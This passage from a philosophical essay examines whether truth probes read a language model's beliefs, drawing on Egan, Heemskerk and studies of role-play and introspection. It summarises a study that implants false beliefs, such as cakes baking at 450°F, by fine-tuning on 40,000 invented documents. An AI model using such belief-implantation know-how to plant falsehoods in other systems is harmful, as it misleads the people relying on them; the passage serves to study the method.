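Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 sentences, and it has the right belief about 900 of them and a common misconception about the rest. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score 90%. Another probe might pick up something else, such as what reference books say, and score 100%. Researchers who picked the more accurate probe would pick the wrong one. If they used only sentences about which the model is sure to be right, both probes would score 100%, so they could not use accuracy to choose between them. The worry is realistic, since the probes for addition often recovered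 a correct digit when the model gave a wrong answer.

So researchers need other evidence of what a model believes when it is wrong. Chalmers suggests looking at how stable its answers are. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, it probably has a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording of the prompt, it seems to be making different judgements at different times.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made the task easier by implanting false beliefs themselves, so they knew which beliefs to look for. One of their 24 falsehoods was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. One method was to write a persuasive prompt. Another was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents that supported the falsehood, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then counted how often a probe fitted to ordinary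 true and false statements classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false.

Most studies would count a probe as mistaken if it labeled "cakes bake at 450°F" as true. But if the model has really come to believe this, a probe that reads belief should label it true. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a probe is meant to detect truth or belief before they can say whether its accuracy score is good.

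After either method, the probe classified most of the falsehoods as true, but not the most blatant ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Yet the two methods affected behaviour very differently. Models trained on the invented documents mostly stuck to the falsehood, even when the researchers told them to reason from first principles or had another model argue against them. Models that had only read the prompt often abandoned the falsehood.

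Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models never really believed the falsehoods. The probe's readings also fit the view that the models believed them until challenged. Choosing between these views requires deciding how stable a belief must be, which Herrmann and Levinstein leave open.

The team also fitted stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Even when a probe caught a falsehood, the model did not necessarily disbelieve it. One such probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text is. The invented documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

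*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a similar doubt about falsehoods that people in some past era believed. The study's truth probes scored well on ordinary statements in a chat, ranking a true one above a false one 92% of the time in one model and 99% in another. But the researchers warn that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, not whether the model believes it. Another probe, fitted to separate falsehoods that people once believed from other falsehoods, had a direction almost at right angles to the truth probe's. The activations therefore seem to carry two distinct properties, and the scores alone can't show which of them, if either, is belief.

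### Content as the theorist's gloss

The presupposition argument assumes that a label can get a state's content right or wrong. The philosopher Frances Egan thinks this is partly a mistake. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she holds that the vehicles of representation are real parts of a mechanism, but that their contents depend partly on what the theorist wants to explain.

We can describe an adding machine with two mappings. One groups the machine's physical states into symbols, and the other assigns a number to each symbol. When the machine is in the states that stand for 2 and 3, it goes into the state that stands for 5. Only the physical states cause this change, but interpreting them as numbers lets us see it as addition.

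Egan applies the same idea to neuroscience. Egan's "theory proper" includes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, how the mechanism computes it, and which outside conditions the mechanism's states normally correlate with. Content belongs to a "gloss" that connects this theory with the ability it is meant to explain, such as seeing. The old dispute over what the frog's visual state represents therefore has no single answer. "Fly" suits an explanation of how the frog survives in its pond, and "small, dark, moving thing" suits an explanation of how its visual system works.

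Theorists still cannot choose any content they like. Someone who interpreted a system's states as share prices would need those states to follow the market, and would also have to explain how the system's use of them contributes to the ability in question. Misrepresentation also remains possible, because once a theorist has settled on "fly" as the content, the state is wrong whenever it occurs when no fly is present.

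On Egan's view, the label, or gloss, that a researcher chooses for the classifier's state is part of what gives the state its content, so labelling it "horse" is not a guess at a hidden fact. The state is 70% accurate relative to that gloss and 100% accurate relative to "pasture". Two researchers with different purposes could use different glosses without disagreeing, provided each could justify theirs. The presupposition argument is therefore much weaker on this view.

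We lose the idea of an error that belongs to the classifier itself. One speaker in the dialogue about misrepresentation says that a theory should explain how a state can be wrong "by its own lights", without relying on an interpreter. Wu agrees, and adds that even if content is a gloss, something must make a system eligible for it. Egan deliberately offers no general answer, only an account of when a theory of some cognitive ability posits representations. That may satisfy a neuroscientist who studies vision, but it is less satisfying to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot lied, because the answer should not depend on what the investigator finds convenient to explain.

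*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) argues that some contents do belong to the theory proper. Heemskerk accepts Egan's two requirements. The first is that scientists must distinguish states partly by their content, in such a way that a different content would make a difference to the system. The second is that the content must not depend on what helps scientists communicate.

Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of cells in monkeys' brains that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape, such as the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance apart from shape, such as the texture of the skin. They found that a cell's response depended on

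a · x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

where x describes the face and a is the cell's own list of weights. Some cells gave most of the weight to shape and others to appearance. Since both types combine their inputs in the same way, Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao told them apart by what they represent.

Egan could reply that cells with different weights compute different functions, or that the correlations between cells and faces are already in the theory proper. Heemskerk answers that without the features they stand for, the weights would be arbitrary numbers that explain nothing about recognising faces. There are also too many correlations. For example, faces usually appear with hands, but hands play no part in recognising a face.

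Heemskerk narrows the candidates by asking what earlier stages can detect and what later stages can decode. Suppose the label "green before 2040 or blue after it" fits every response a state has produced so far. If nothing in the system tracks the date, the system can't detect that property, so the state can't represent it.

This is a good reason to think the system itself limits which labels are acceptable, but the contents this reasoning supports are rather technical. Heemskerk concedes that "face" is only a gloss on what Chang and Tsao's cells represent, because the study gives no precise definition of a face and no sign that the cells encode one. By that standard, a state in the classifier might represent some measurable arrangement of curves, and "horse" would be the researcher's shorthand for it.

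Heemskerk's view also makes the original argument more specific. A probe's score measures what the researcher can read from a state, but on this view the state's content depends on what the rest of the system can read from it. Heemskerk says the hypothesis that the brain decodes faces as Chang and Tsao did needs further testing. Harding's interventions are one way to test such a hypothesis in an artificial network.

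### Labels that researchers revise

Perhaps researchers can begin without settling any of this. Egan points out that a content can serve as a temporary placeholder, as when a vision scientist calls a structure an "edge" before the mechanism is known. Similarly, a researcher could call the classifier's state a horse state for now and rename it after finding that empty fields activate it.

According to Williams and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early belief probes generalised badly and argued that a belief must also guide behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new sets of sentences to address these failures and intervened on the states they found to see whether the model's answers changed.

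Williams and colleagues describe a similar development in research on introspection. Early studies of introspection in language models measured only the accuracy of the models' reports about their internal states. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that models have plenty of information about systems like themselves, so they could give accurate reports by inference, without direct access to their own states. Long and other researchers then tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. This test still uses accuracy, but the difference between the two scores should depend on whether the first model has direct access to its states or only infers them.

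Both cases show that people can improve a doubtful interpretation, but that new data alone are not enough. When the probes failed on "not", researchers could have kept the label "truth" and concluded that the models were confused about negation. They instead decided the label was wrong, because they had some idea of what a belief is. Anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France should reject the sentence that says it isn't, and a model that answers such questions sensibly presumably has no trouble with negation.

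*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) makes a related complaint about benchmarks. Researchers who ask only whether the evidence supports each inference from a score can avoid the question of whether the thing they measure is real, but this approach does little to help them say what that thing is.

Williams and colleagues think philosophers can supply some of what is missing. Different theories of content suggest different experiments, so a researcher who knows several theories is less likely to rely on a probe alone. Philosophers of science also offer reasons to doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features depending on settings that researchers choose, and Williams and colleagues think the best division may depend on whether the aim is to control a model, predict it or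 detect deception. That seems right about how finely to divide a network's activity, but it doesn't make "horse" and "pasture" equally good labels for the classifier's state, because a developer who chose the wrong label would try to repair the wrong part.

### Which versions of the claim stand

Researchers can report an accuracy score without assuming anything about what a state represents, if they claim only that the score measures prediction.

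Accuracy can also be evidence of content, both under the principle of charity and on any theory that bases content partly on past success. The pattern of errors is often better evidence than their number. If the state in the example were a horse detector that missed 30% of horses at random, about 105 of its 150 misses should have been horses in pastures, but none were. This is overwhelming evidence that the errors are not random, but it is evidence against "horse" as the state's content only on some theories, and Millikan's may not be one of them.

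The claim does hold for anyone who says that a state is mistaken, or that a model believes something it does not say. They must attribute a particular content to the state and have a reason to prefer it to rival contents. The accuracy score can be only part of that reason, because a rival label may fit equally well or better. But they don't need a complete theory of content. For instance, a state that later layers do not respond to at all is not a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, and researchers can find this out without deciding between Millikan's and Neander's theories.

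This requirement also applies to interventions. Geiger and colleagues recognise that calling a network's departure from an algorithm an error means preferring that algorithm to one that fits the network better.
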